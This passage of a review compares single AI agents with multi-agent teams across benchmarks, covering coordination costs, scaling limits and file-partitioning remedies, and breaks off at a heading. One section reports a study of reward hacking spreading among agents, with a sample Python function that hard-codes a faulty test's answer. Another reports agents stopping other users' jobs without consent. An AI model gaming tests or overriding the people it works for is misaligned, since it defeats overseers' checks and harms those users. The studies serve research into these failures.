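CooperBench's solo baseline gave one agent the same work as a pair. An equal-budget comparison also gives the single agent as much computation as the team. Such comparisons are rare. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) surveyed 25 papers on agents and retrieval and listed cost-normalised comparisons between systems among the methods missing from the field.

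Researchers first have to choose a unit for the budget. Reasoning tokens are easy to limit, but that limit doesn't count what the agents read, and teams read more than a single agent does. A dollar budget counts the reading but also depends on discounts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested one agent that played all the roles of a multi-agent workflow in a single conversation. The single agent did as well as separate agents running the same model and cost much less, largely because the provider could reuse the processing of the earlier conversation.

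The lone agent also needs a sensible way to spend its larger budget. It can keep revising one answer, or make several separate attempts and submit the best. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent revise its work until its run cost as much as the average team run. This improved its results on most of the four tasks, but the team still had an advantage, which *SwarmBench* attributes partly to orchestration. Unlike the lone agent, the orchestrator could also choose helpers with different strengths.

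These experiments don't measure speed. A team that only matches a single agent on the same budget may still be worth using if it finishes sooner.

### The Google and MIT study

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) compared 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covered 180 configurations when it appeared in December 2025 and all 260 after a later update.

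They kept the prompts and tools the same and tested five architectures:

- **Single:** one agent does the whole task in one context window.
- **Independent:** three agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents of equal standing debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
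- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues say the budgets were equal, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps. Three decentralised agents, with three steps each in each of three rounds, could take 27 in total, and the workers in a centralised team could take 45. The number of successes per 1,000 tokens also fell much more steeply than the success rate, which can't happen if every architecture used the same total. Perhaps only the number of reasoning tokens was equal, and the teams read more. The teams seem to have had more computation than the single agents, which makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so.

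### Overhead, error amplification and redundancy

Kim and colleagues define overhead by the number of turns, T, that a team takes compared with a single agent:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Error amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. Redundancy is the average similarity between the agents' outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Architecture | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Error amplification | Redundancy |
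|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 0.48 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.50 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 0.41 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 0.46 |

The success rates are averages over the four benchmarks of the first version. Decentralised teams took more than three times as many turns as single agents, but their success rate was about one percentage point higher.

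The error amplification figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. The preprint originally defined the metric as a ratio of failure probabilities, but single agents failed in 53.4 percent of trials, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9. The revised version explains that the values come from an analysis of the run logs and adds a separate metric for failed tasks. The rate of factual errors was 4.6 percent higher for independent teams than for single agents, and on average 22.7 percent lower for teams whose members checked each other's work.

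### Gains and losses by type of task

The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
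| Workbench | Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Kim and colleagues rate Finance Agent and PlanCraft as almost equally complex, so complexity can't explain why teams did so well on one and so badly on the other. They point to how the work can be divided. In Finance Agent, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, every step uses up materials and changes which steps are possible next, so agents that plan separately soon rely on an outdated inventory.

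The 2026 version added two benchmarks that involve programming, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from GitHub, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Averaged over the nine models in the published results, single agents solved 52 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, and the four kinds of team solved between 44 and 51 percent. On Terminal-Bench, single agents solved 34 percent and teams between 28 and 35 percent.

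### The predictive model

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and the coordination metrics. It also includes interactions, which allow the effect of one factor to depend on another. They tested the regression on configurations they had not used to fit it, measuring its accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score.

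| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| R² on left-out configurations | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Interaction of single-agent score and team size | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Interaction of efficiency and number of tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Interaction of error amplification and number of tools | −0.097 (p = 0.007) | 0.022 (p = 0.332) |
| Best architecture chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |

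With two more benchmarks, most of the relationships became weaker, and the evidence that errors spread more in tasks with many tools disappeared. R² rises to 0.413 if a model's average single-agent score replaces the general index of its ability. The interpretation also changed. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a January 2026 summary for Google Research, Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems when the architecture is right. The title of the journal article puts almost the opposite emphasis.

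The 87 percent applies to configurations from benchmarks used to fit the regression. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the regression predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

The regression also can't show that lower overhead would raise a team's score. Each coordination metric has one fixed value per architecture, used for every model and benchmark, so the metrics mostly just identify which of the five architectures was used.

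### The capability-saturation threshold

Teams help less as single agents get better, which Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable result. Adding agents rarely helps once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. When a single agent usually succeeds, a team has little left to improve but still has to coordinate.

The preprint derives the threshold from the part of the regression that contains the number of agents, n, and the single agent's score, P:

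(0.063 − 0.408 · P) · log(1 + n)

The bracket is zero when P is 0.063/0.408, or 0.154. P is measured here in standard deviations from the average, and 0.154 corresponds to a score of about 45 percent. This part of the regression predicts that a team's score rises as the team grows if P is below 0.154, and falls if P is above it.

The statistical support is weaker than 260 configurations might suggest, because results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other and the configurations form only six such groups. The threshold depends on the interaction between the single agent's score and team size, and after a correction for this grouping, the interaction's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues treat the threshold as confirmed because the single agent's score was itself still a significant predictor (p = 0.004), but that could simply reflect that some tasks are easier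 for single agents and teams alike. They called their regression a universal equation for agentic systems in the preprint, but in the journal they more cautiously describe the threshold as a "practical selection rule".

### The test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 percent of configurations on the two programming benchmarks. The preprint reports 16 configurations, so 94 percent means 15 correct predictions.

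The published scores cover nine models on two benchmarks, which gives 18 cases. If the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams, the rule is right in 17 cases, again 94 percent. This counts a single-agent score of exactly 45 percent as above the threshold. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which solved 65 percent of tasks alone and 70 percent in a decentralised team.

Picking the best of four teams makes it easy for teams to win when the single agent does badly. Comparing the single agent with every team separately gives a less flattering result:

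| Single-agent score | Comparisons | Team better | Equal | Team worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 36 | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| 45% or higher | 36 | 1 | 1 | 34 |

The advice to use one agent was almost always right when the score was above the threshold. Below it, a given team did better than a single agent in only about two thirds of cases, so a low score is a reason to try a team but doesn't reliably predict that the team will do better.

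Each score comes from only 20 tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval typically extends about 20 percentage points either way. In 7 of the 17 cases the rule predicted correctly, the single agent and the best team differed by at most one task. Luck in the single agent's score also biases the results toward the rule, as it may have in *TeamBench*, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap above the threshold, where single agents averaged 64 percent and teams 50.

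### Coordination patterns in a Chalmers thesis

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, Agha and Miqdad (2026) found a team that helped well above the threshold. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, for 30 tasks from the TestEval benchmark. They compared a single agent with a pipeline (the sequential team) and an orchestrator with workers (the hierarchical team). Each of the three setups did every task three times, for 270 runs in total.

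| Pattern | Success rate | Average cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 | $0.10 |
| Sequential | 92.2% | $0.089 | $0.10 |
| Hierarchical | 54.4% | $0.308 | $0.57 |

Agha and Miqdad measured cost but did not equalise it. The sequential team cost only 7 percent more than the single agent, though, so that comparison is close to an equal-budget test. The hierarchical team cost almost four times as much and did far worse. In every task it failed, Agha and Miqdad found a bottleneck in the information that went through the orchestrator.

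The sequential team's lead, 92 percent to 81, is a difference of 10 successes in 90 runs. The experiment used one model and one benchmark, and Agha and Miqdad did not tune the prompts for each pattern. Still, the gain is a reason for caution in applying the 45 percent threshold to every kind of team, especially since the Google and MIT study included no pipelines.

### A larger budget for one agent on SWE-bench

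*EvoMAS* (2026) reports another gain above the threshold. EvoMAS is a system that generates designs for teams of agents and improves them by an evolutionary process. Its evaluation on SWE-bench Verified included single agents with similar or larger token budgets. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | 2.3 | 33.6% |
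| One agent, restarted until the budget ran out | 29 | 33.6% |
| Best of 6 separate runs | 24 | 37.0% |
| Best of 10 separate runs | 40 | 37.8% |
| EvoMAS | 29 | 42.7% |

With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent solved 70.4 percent of tasks in one run and 71.4 percent with restarts. EvoMAS was 7.7 percentage points ahead at an equal budget.

The restarted agent is a suspiciously weak baseline. It used more than 12 times as many tokens as one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but didn't solve a larger share of tasks, whereas the single agent tested by Sander and colleagues solved many more tasks over three runs than in one. The best-of-10 result is a fairer comparison because a language model chose among the attempts, as one does in EvoMAS. In that comparison, the team led by about five points and used fewer tokens.

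### Work too large for one agent

Four of the six benchmarks in the Google and MIT study aren't about software. The SWE-bench tasks are, but each requires one repair that a single agent can make within its context window. The study therefore tests whether several agents should share a job that one agent could attempt. It doesn't cover jobs too large for any one agent, such as writing a browser.

A single agent's success rate on such a job would be close to zero, so a team would be the better choice under a literal reading of the threshold. But the low scores in the study had a different cause, since they came mostly from weak models on small tasks. The threshold is more useful for the parts of a large project. If an orchestrator can divide the project into pieces that one agent usually gets right, each piece should probably go to one agent. The threshold doesn't determine how many pieces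 can go ahead at the same time.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.724, and conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. This follows only if the budget stays fixed as the team grows. A company that puts a hundred agents on a large program would normally pay for more tokens too. Even in the study's own small test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

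There is also a theoretical argument for a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases it on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose that Y is the right answer, C is everything relevant to it, and M is a message that one agent writes after reading C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that reads only the message can't know more about the answer than an agent that reads everything. In the paper's tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents did at least as well as teams with the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument assumes that one agent can read all of C and make good use of it. With a codebase larger than the context window, it can't, and a summary from another agent may be the best information it can get.

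Two experiments on larger programming jobs give mixed results. In *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026), agents wrote whole repositories, and the single agent had about as much computing time as the team, a median of 29.8 node-hours against 30. The team's programs passed 48.25 percent of the tests, a small gain over the single agent's 45.80 percent. Neither produced a repository that fully met its task in 520 attempts.

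*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares the costs of a simple loop and a multi-agent workflow that reached the same result in translating a scientific program file by file. Both used Claude Code with Opus 5. The loop cost about 40 percent as much as the workflow and took about the same time per file. Each was run only once, but the team saved no time even though the job was long and had an obvious division into files.

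## Experiments with larger groups: from ten agents to hundreds

In CooperBench, the success rate fell from 69 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four, yet one project used about a thousand agents on a single machine-checked proof. Experiments with ten or more agents help explain this contrast. Some losses grow with the number of agents, while others depend on how information is divided among them and can be large even with two agents.

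Only some of these experiments involve code. In those, agents search open-source software for security flaws, build a game in a shared repository, solve programming problems that contain a faulty test, or compete to merge pull requests before a release. In the others, they solve number puzzles, trade facts to finish office tasks, share a computing budget or book medical appointments. The types of failure in these other tasks apply to software better than the percentages do, because software agents can usually read most of what they need in the repository, and a failing test can show that two parts don't fit. Agents in a puzzle may depend entirely on what others send them.

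### Puzzles with the data split among the agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams in which each agent has an equal share of some data and must give an answer that depends on all the shares. Its 30 tasks fall into three levels. Level I tasks combine one partial result from each agent, for example to find the largest number. In Level II tasks, agents mainly need information from their neighbours, as in a running total, where each agent has to know the sum so far. In Level III tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

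Teams had between 2 and 100 agents. Each agent's share stayed about the same size, so the total amount of data grew with the team. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent and measured what the team lost by comparison:

RCC = 1 − SR(k) / SR(1)

The relative coordination cost (RCC) is 1 − SR(k)/SR(1), where SR(k) is the success rate of a team of k agents and SR(1) is the success rate of one agent with the same data. On Level II tasks with the data for ten agents, for example, the single agent succeeded 73.3 percent of the time and the team 22.0 percent. The RCC is 1 − 22.0/73.3 = 0.70, which means that the team's success rate was 70 percent lower than the single agent's.

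These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, one of three open models in the study. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate, then the team's, with the loss in brackets.

| Team size | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7%, 82.0% (15%) | 90.0%, 62.0% (31%) | 80.0%, 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7%, 51.3% (33%) | 73.3%, 22.0% (70%) | 60.0%, 9.0% (85%) |
| 50 | 33.3%, 18.0% (46%) | 30.0%, 6.0% (80%) | 26.7%, 0% (100%) |
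| 100 | 20.0%, 10.0% (50%) | 13.3%, 5.0% (62%) | 10.0%, 0% (100%) |

The loss relative to a single agent was between 15 and 49 percent with two agents and between 80 and 100 percent with 50 agents on the two harder levels. The Level II loss appears to shrink between 50 and 100 agents because the single agent also did worse as the data grew and its score came closer to the team's, not because the team recovered.

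The exact values are doubtful, because the paper's overall results list a success rate of 34.4 percent for the same model in teams of two, while the three levels in the table average 61.7 percent. Success falls steeply with team size in both sets of figures.

The single agent received the whole input, so the comparison measures the effect of a split that the tasks didn't need. An average share was only 312 tokens long, so a hundred of them would total about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's context window. The scoring is also stricter than it would be in software, because every agent had to submit the right answer, while a software team needs only one working program.

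The agents generally chose sensible partners. Twenty DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent nearly all their messages to one agent when finding the largest number, and mostly wrote to their neighbours when computing the running total. The paper's averages imply that each DeepSeek agent sent about 11 messages in a team of 10, and about 14 in teams of 20 and of 100. From 20 to 100 agents, total messages grew roughly in proportion to the size of the team rather than to its square.

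An agent that needs data from 99 others can't get it with 14 direct messages, although sending so few would be a good sign in a well-divided program. Many agents gave up too soon. In one team of 100, an agent submitted a checksum, which depends on every piece of the data, after contacting only 28 of the others. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, half of them successful. Agents answered too early in 112 runs, submitted different answers in 90, and miscalculated with all the data in hand in 86. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

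On Level III, no run succeeded when one agent became a central collector, receiving far more messages than average, whereas a third of the runs without such an agent succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the collector had too much data to process. An orchestrator can become a bottleneck in the same way.

### The same work with facts together or scattered

*SILO-BENCH* changes the number of agents and the amount of data together. A clinic experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) separates the effect of scattered facts more clearly. The paper uses four settings, including the clinic, to study agents that work for different people but share a scarce resource. In each setting, it compares a team in which every person has their own agent with one agent that serves everybody.

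In the clinic, urgent patients call while the calendar is full. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time. Teams had 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. A patient's facts arrived in a single call in half of the scenarios and over two to five calls in the rest, for example because a relative phoned with part of the story.

| Model | Facts in one call: one agent | Facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: one agent | Scattered facts: team |
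|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

With three of the five models, teams of at least 17 agents came within four percentage points of the single agent when each patient's facts were kept together, but fell 15 to 36 points behind when the facts were scattered. A large group can therefore do nearly as well as one agent if each member already has the information it needs for its part. In software development, dividing the work by module is meant to ensure this.

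Claude Opus 5 is an exception, since its teams trailed by 12 to 14 points either way. In 80 percent of the scattered cases that its teams missed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. Its agents often offered the patient a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

In the clinic, teams without a messaging tool did at least as well as teams with one for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. The agents without the tool could still read shared patient notes, so this result agrees with Destefanis and Aste's finding that shared files can replace many separate messages.

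Written notes help only if agents recognise which facts are worth writing down. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5, were right in about 85 percent of cases, and groups running the other models in 17 to 36 percent. The groups had only four agents, so the loss in accuracy came from how the facts were divided rather than from group size.

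### Free help in teams of ten and twenty

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided information in the same way but doubled the team to ten agents. They also removed the ordinary reasons not to cooperate. The agents work in a simulated company and hold 100 facts between them, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four facts. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request facts, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they like, at no cost. They are instructed to maximise the whole company's revenue, although sending a fact earns the sender nothing.

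A simple script that always requests facts, answers requests and submits tasks completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Ten Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 161, and ten agents running OpenAI's o3 completed 34. To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the harness answered every request, the o3 agents reached 95 percent of the script's total. When the harness made the requests and the agents answered, they reached 15 percent. The o3 agents could therefore do the tasks but failed to share facts, and some wrote that a fact would make a "great bargaining chip". A small bonus for each fact sent almost tripled their output.

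With 20 agents, seven of the eight models completed more tasks in total. But the script completed almost twice as many too, and most models fell further behind it:

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of the script's total | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79%, then 73% | 3.1, then 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65%, then 51% | 3.5, then 5.9 |
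| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50%, then 47% | 4.4, then 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41%, then 20% | 10.3, then 9.4 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17%, then 18% | 29.0, then 35.2 |

For the first three models in the table, doubling the team multiplied the total number of messages by about 2.5. Messages therefore grew faster than the team, but much less than the fourfold increase expected if they rose with the number of pairs. DeepSeek-R1's result is uncertain because its averages have a margin of error of more than 30 tasks.

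Yadav and colleagues report a much sharper decline in "pipeline efficiency", the share of completable tasks that agents actually submit. In their figures, it falls from 99.8 percent with ten agents to 73.2 percent with 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for o3-mini. However, the figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum, so they measure something different from the figures for ten. Calculated the same way, the figures for ten agents are 80.5 and 51.4 percent, and the declines are only about seven and five percentage points.

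Twenty agents were therefore less efficient than ten, but the best models still got most of the benefit of a larger team. Output could grow because each new agent came with its own tasks, as in Gustafson's argument about jobs that grow with the number of processors.

### Agents that never act

Larger teams can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for a decision that affects everyone. In another setting from *Worse Together*, 4, 8 or 16 researchers each have an agent that looks after their computing jobs overnight. The jobs share one token budget and start automatically. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. If no agent stops any of them, the budget runs out when every job is about a third done and nothing finishes, so the agents have to agree on what to cut.

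The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents averaged 30 percent, while a single Opus 5 agent averaged 64 percent. Teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents averaged 12 percent, and a single Sonnet 5 agent averaged 32 percent.

With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents, so the number of active agents fell from between two and three to fewer than two. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent, but the number of active agents rose from about three to about four. The scenarios differed between team sizes, which makes the comparison less exact. Paliskara and colleagues found that low participation, late starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs were associated with the lower scores of larger teams.

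GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, presumably because someone had finally made cuts, though the researchers who owned those jobs might still have objected.

A lead agent helped at every team size, even when it could only advise. Unlike the coordinator in Destefanis and Aste's runs, this lead had authority, because the other agents were told to follow its decisions. A lead that was also told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the single agent in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. That comparison favours the lead, because the single agent was told to do its best for everyone and wasn't told to rank jobs by value.

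### Four agents and one merge queue

Of these settings, the closest to ordinary software work has only four agents, so it can't show the effect of size, but its agents also fail to set priorities. Each agent has to repair a pull request and merge it before a release. The pull requests have to pass automated checks on one or two shared machines, and there isn't enough machine time for all four. In one scenario, the checks need 130 minutes, but the release is 105 minutes away. The best plan is to leave out the least important pull request, a formatting option, and merge the other three, which include a security fix.

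Teams of Opus 5 agents merged 81 percent of the value of the best plan, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents merged 78 percent. A single agent that handled all four pull requests merged 92 percent with Opus 5 and 93 percent with Sonnet 5. The single agent nearly always merged the more valuable of two pull requests first, while the teams did so in fewer than half of the pairs.

In the scenario with one machine, adding a lead without further guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 percent. Telling all four agents the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97 percent. The single agent had to work out that order for itself, so these scores show how useful clear priorities are, but not that teams are better than one agent.

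The best remedy differed between the four settings. In the last setting, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and an agent could place the order before reading the others' messages.

| Setting | Main problem | What helped most | What made little difference or did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | No agent decided which jobs to drop | A lead that ranks jobs by value | Extra instructions to defer to the lead |
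| Merge queue | Agents merged without regard to value | A stated order of priority | A lead without guidance |
| Clinic | Agents put patients off or ignored facts from relatives | Instructions to book the same day and act on such facts | A messaging tool, for most models |
| Group orders | Agents ordered before reading messages | Blocking the order until the agent has read them | Letting only a lead place the order |

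For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the team had ignored one person's request. Trying again with no other change fixed 46 percent of the Opus 5 cases, and blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent. A software harness could apply the same rule before a merge, although they did not test this.

### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents in one repository

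In its largest coding test, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that runs in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours and shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic tried five of its models and measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how often they worked on each other's files.

The share of merged pull requests fell as groups grew, and it fell steeply with the oldest models. Eighty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and eighty running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

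Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by "hardly working together at all". This is not necessarily a fault, since agents that keep to their own files are doing what a split by module requires, with few messages and conflicts. But the number of merged pull requests doesn't show whether their parts fitted together. The games were poor in every version, whether the agents formed their own teams, had prescribed roles or took orders from one agent designated as chief executive. The test therefore shows that newer models can merge far more work in groups of 80, but not that 80 agents made a better game than 10.

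Identical agents also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their Git branch the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. The same problem occurred in a team of three in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, where agents claimed the same functions. With more copies of one model, more agents can make the same conflicting choice unless the harness starts them at different times or gives them different tasks.

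Coordination takes much less effort when the agents' results don't depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to specified parts of the same projects.

| Method, with Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
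|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated group | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

The coordinated group seems three times as efficient, but it could search anywhere, and roughly half of its findings were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the cost per flaw comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods largely complemented each other. The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and its forum and reviews at least didn't make it clearly more expensive than independent agents. Unlike a wrong default in a shared function, a missed flaw in one project doesn't break another agent's work.

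### Cheating that spreads through shared code

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up bad solutions from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. If a test in the web shop wrongly expected 10 percent off 50 euros to give 44 euros, an agent could cheat like this:

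```python
def apply_discount(total, percent):
    if total == 50 and percent == 10:
        return 44          # only here to pass the faulty test
    return total - total * percent / 100
```

All agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their colleagues' submissions, which showed whether the harness had accepted each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

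Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent in each network followed Vaid's instructions to cheat from the start, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In the networks where these honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

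The comparison between neighbours shows a correlation, but in the team experiments Vaid chose what each agent saw, so those results support a causal interpretation. Team size by itself had almost no effect. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Network size matters because one bad solution can spread to more agents in a larger network. A larger network can also include more agents that follow the rules, and their warnings about the faulty test kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30 percent.

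None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Behavior also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most real projects don't have a test that only a cheat can pass, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating spreads in practice.

In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. A team that keeps rejected code where other agents can read it may therefore spread a mistake that its reviewer has already caught. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would stop the copying.

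## Experiments on remedies: partitioning, communication rules and training

Many of the losses in these experiments occurred because one agent needed something that another agent knew or had decided. Developers can reduce these losses by dividing the work so that agents need less from each other, by having the harness deliver and check what they exchange, or by training the models to coordinate. Researchers have tried all three, mostly separately and with small teams.

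### Dividing files by their dependencies

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-Coder, a system that decides which agent writes which file of a new program. A language model first turns the requirements into a blueprint listing each file's functions and classes and the other files it imports. Co-Coder then draws a graph with a node for each file and a link for each dependency. It weights each file by the time an agent would need to write it, and each link by the communication needed if different agents write the two files. A link's weight is high if one file defines something the other uses, and low if both only mention something from elsewhere.

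Next, Co-Coder sorts the files into groups and gives each group to one agent. First, any file that more than 40 percent of the others depend on gets its own agent, so that it doesn't hold up a whole group. Files that depend on more than 40 percent of the others go to one agent that puts the program together. Co-Coder groups the rest with Infomap, an algorithm that takes a random walk along the links between files, favoring strong links, and groups files among which the walk tends to stay. Finally, it moves some files out of their groups if other agents could write them at the same time.

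The harness releases a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished, so an agent works from real interfaces instead of guessing them. At the end, a leader runs tests and sends each failure to the agent that owns the file, for up to ten rounds of repairs.

Yang and colleagues express the aim as a cost to minimise:

T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

P is a division of the files among agents. W(P) is the critical path, the longest chain of files that must be written one after another, either because each needs the one before or because one agent writes them all. C(P) is the total weight of the links between files that belong to different agents, and α sets how much communication counts. This formula counts only dependencies between different agents' files, whereas the earlier extension of Amdahl's law counted every pair of agents.

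### Two ways to split six files

One of the test projects is zxcvbn, a six-file Python library that estimates how easy a password is to guess. The paper lists five of its six dependencies. The sixth, for `__main__.py`, is an inference, and the times below are invented.

| File | Minutes to write | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `scoring.py` | 5 | nothing |
| `matching.py` | 6 | `scoring.py` |
| `feedback.py` | 3 | nothing |
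| `time_estimates.py` | 3 | nothing |
| `__init__.py` | 2 | the four files above |
| `__main__.py` | 1 | `__init__.py` |

Suppose that the link between `matching.py` and `scoring.py` costs 3 if it crosses between agents, that every other link costs 1, and that α is 1.

| Division | Critical path W | Communication C | Total T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Split 1: `feedback.py` and `time_estimates.py` go to a second agent | 14 | 2 | 16 |
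| Split 2: `matching.py`, `feedback.py` and `__main__.py` go to a second agent | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The critical path is the same in both splits, because `scoring.py`, `matching.py`, `__init__.py` and `__main__.py` must be written in that order, whoever writes them. Split 2 assigns the files that need the most coordination to different agents, and the extra communication cancels the whole gain from working in parallel.

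Co-Coder relies on its grouping rules rather than calculating T for every possible division, so it can miss a better one. For zxcvbn it formed five groups, and the published statistics are consistent with a division that keeps `scoring.py` and `matching.py` together and gives every other file its own agent. With the values above, T for that division is 19, because the three additional agents add links without shortening the path.

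### Results on 28 projects

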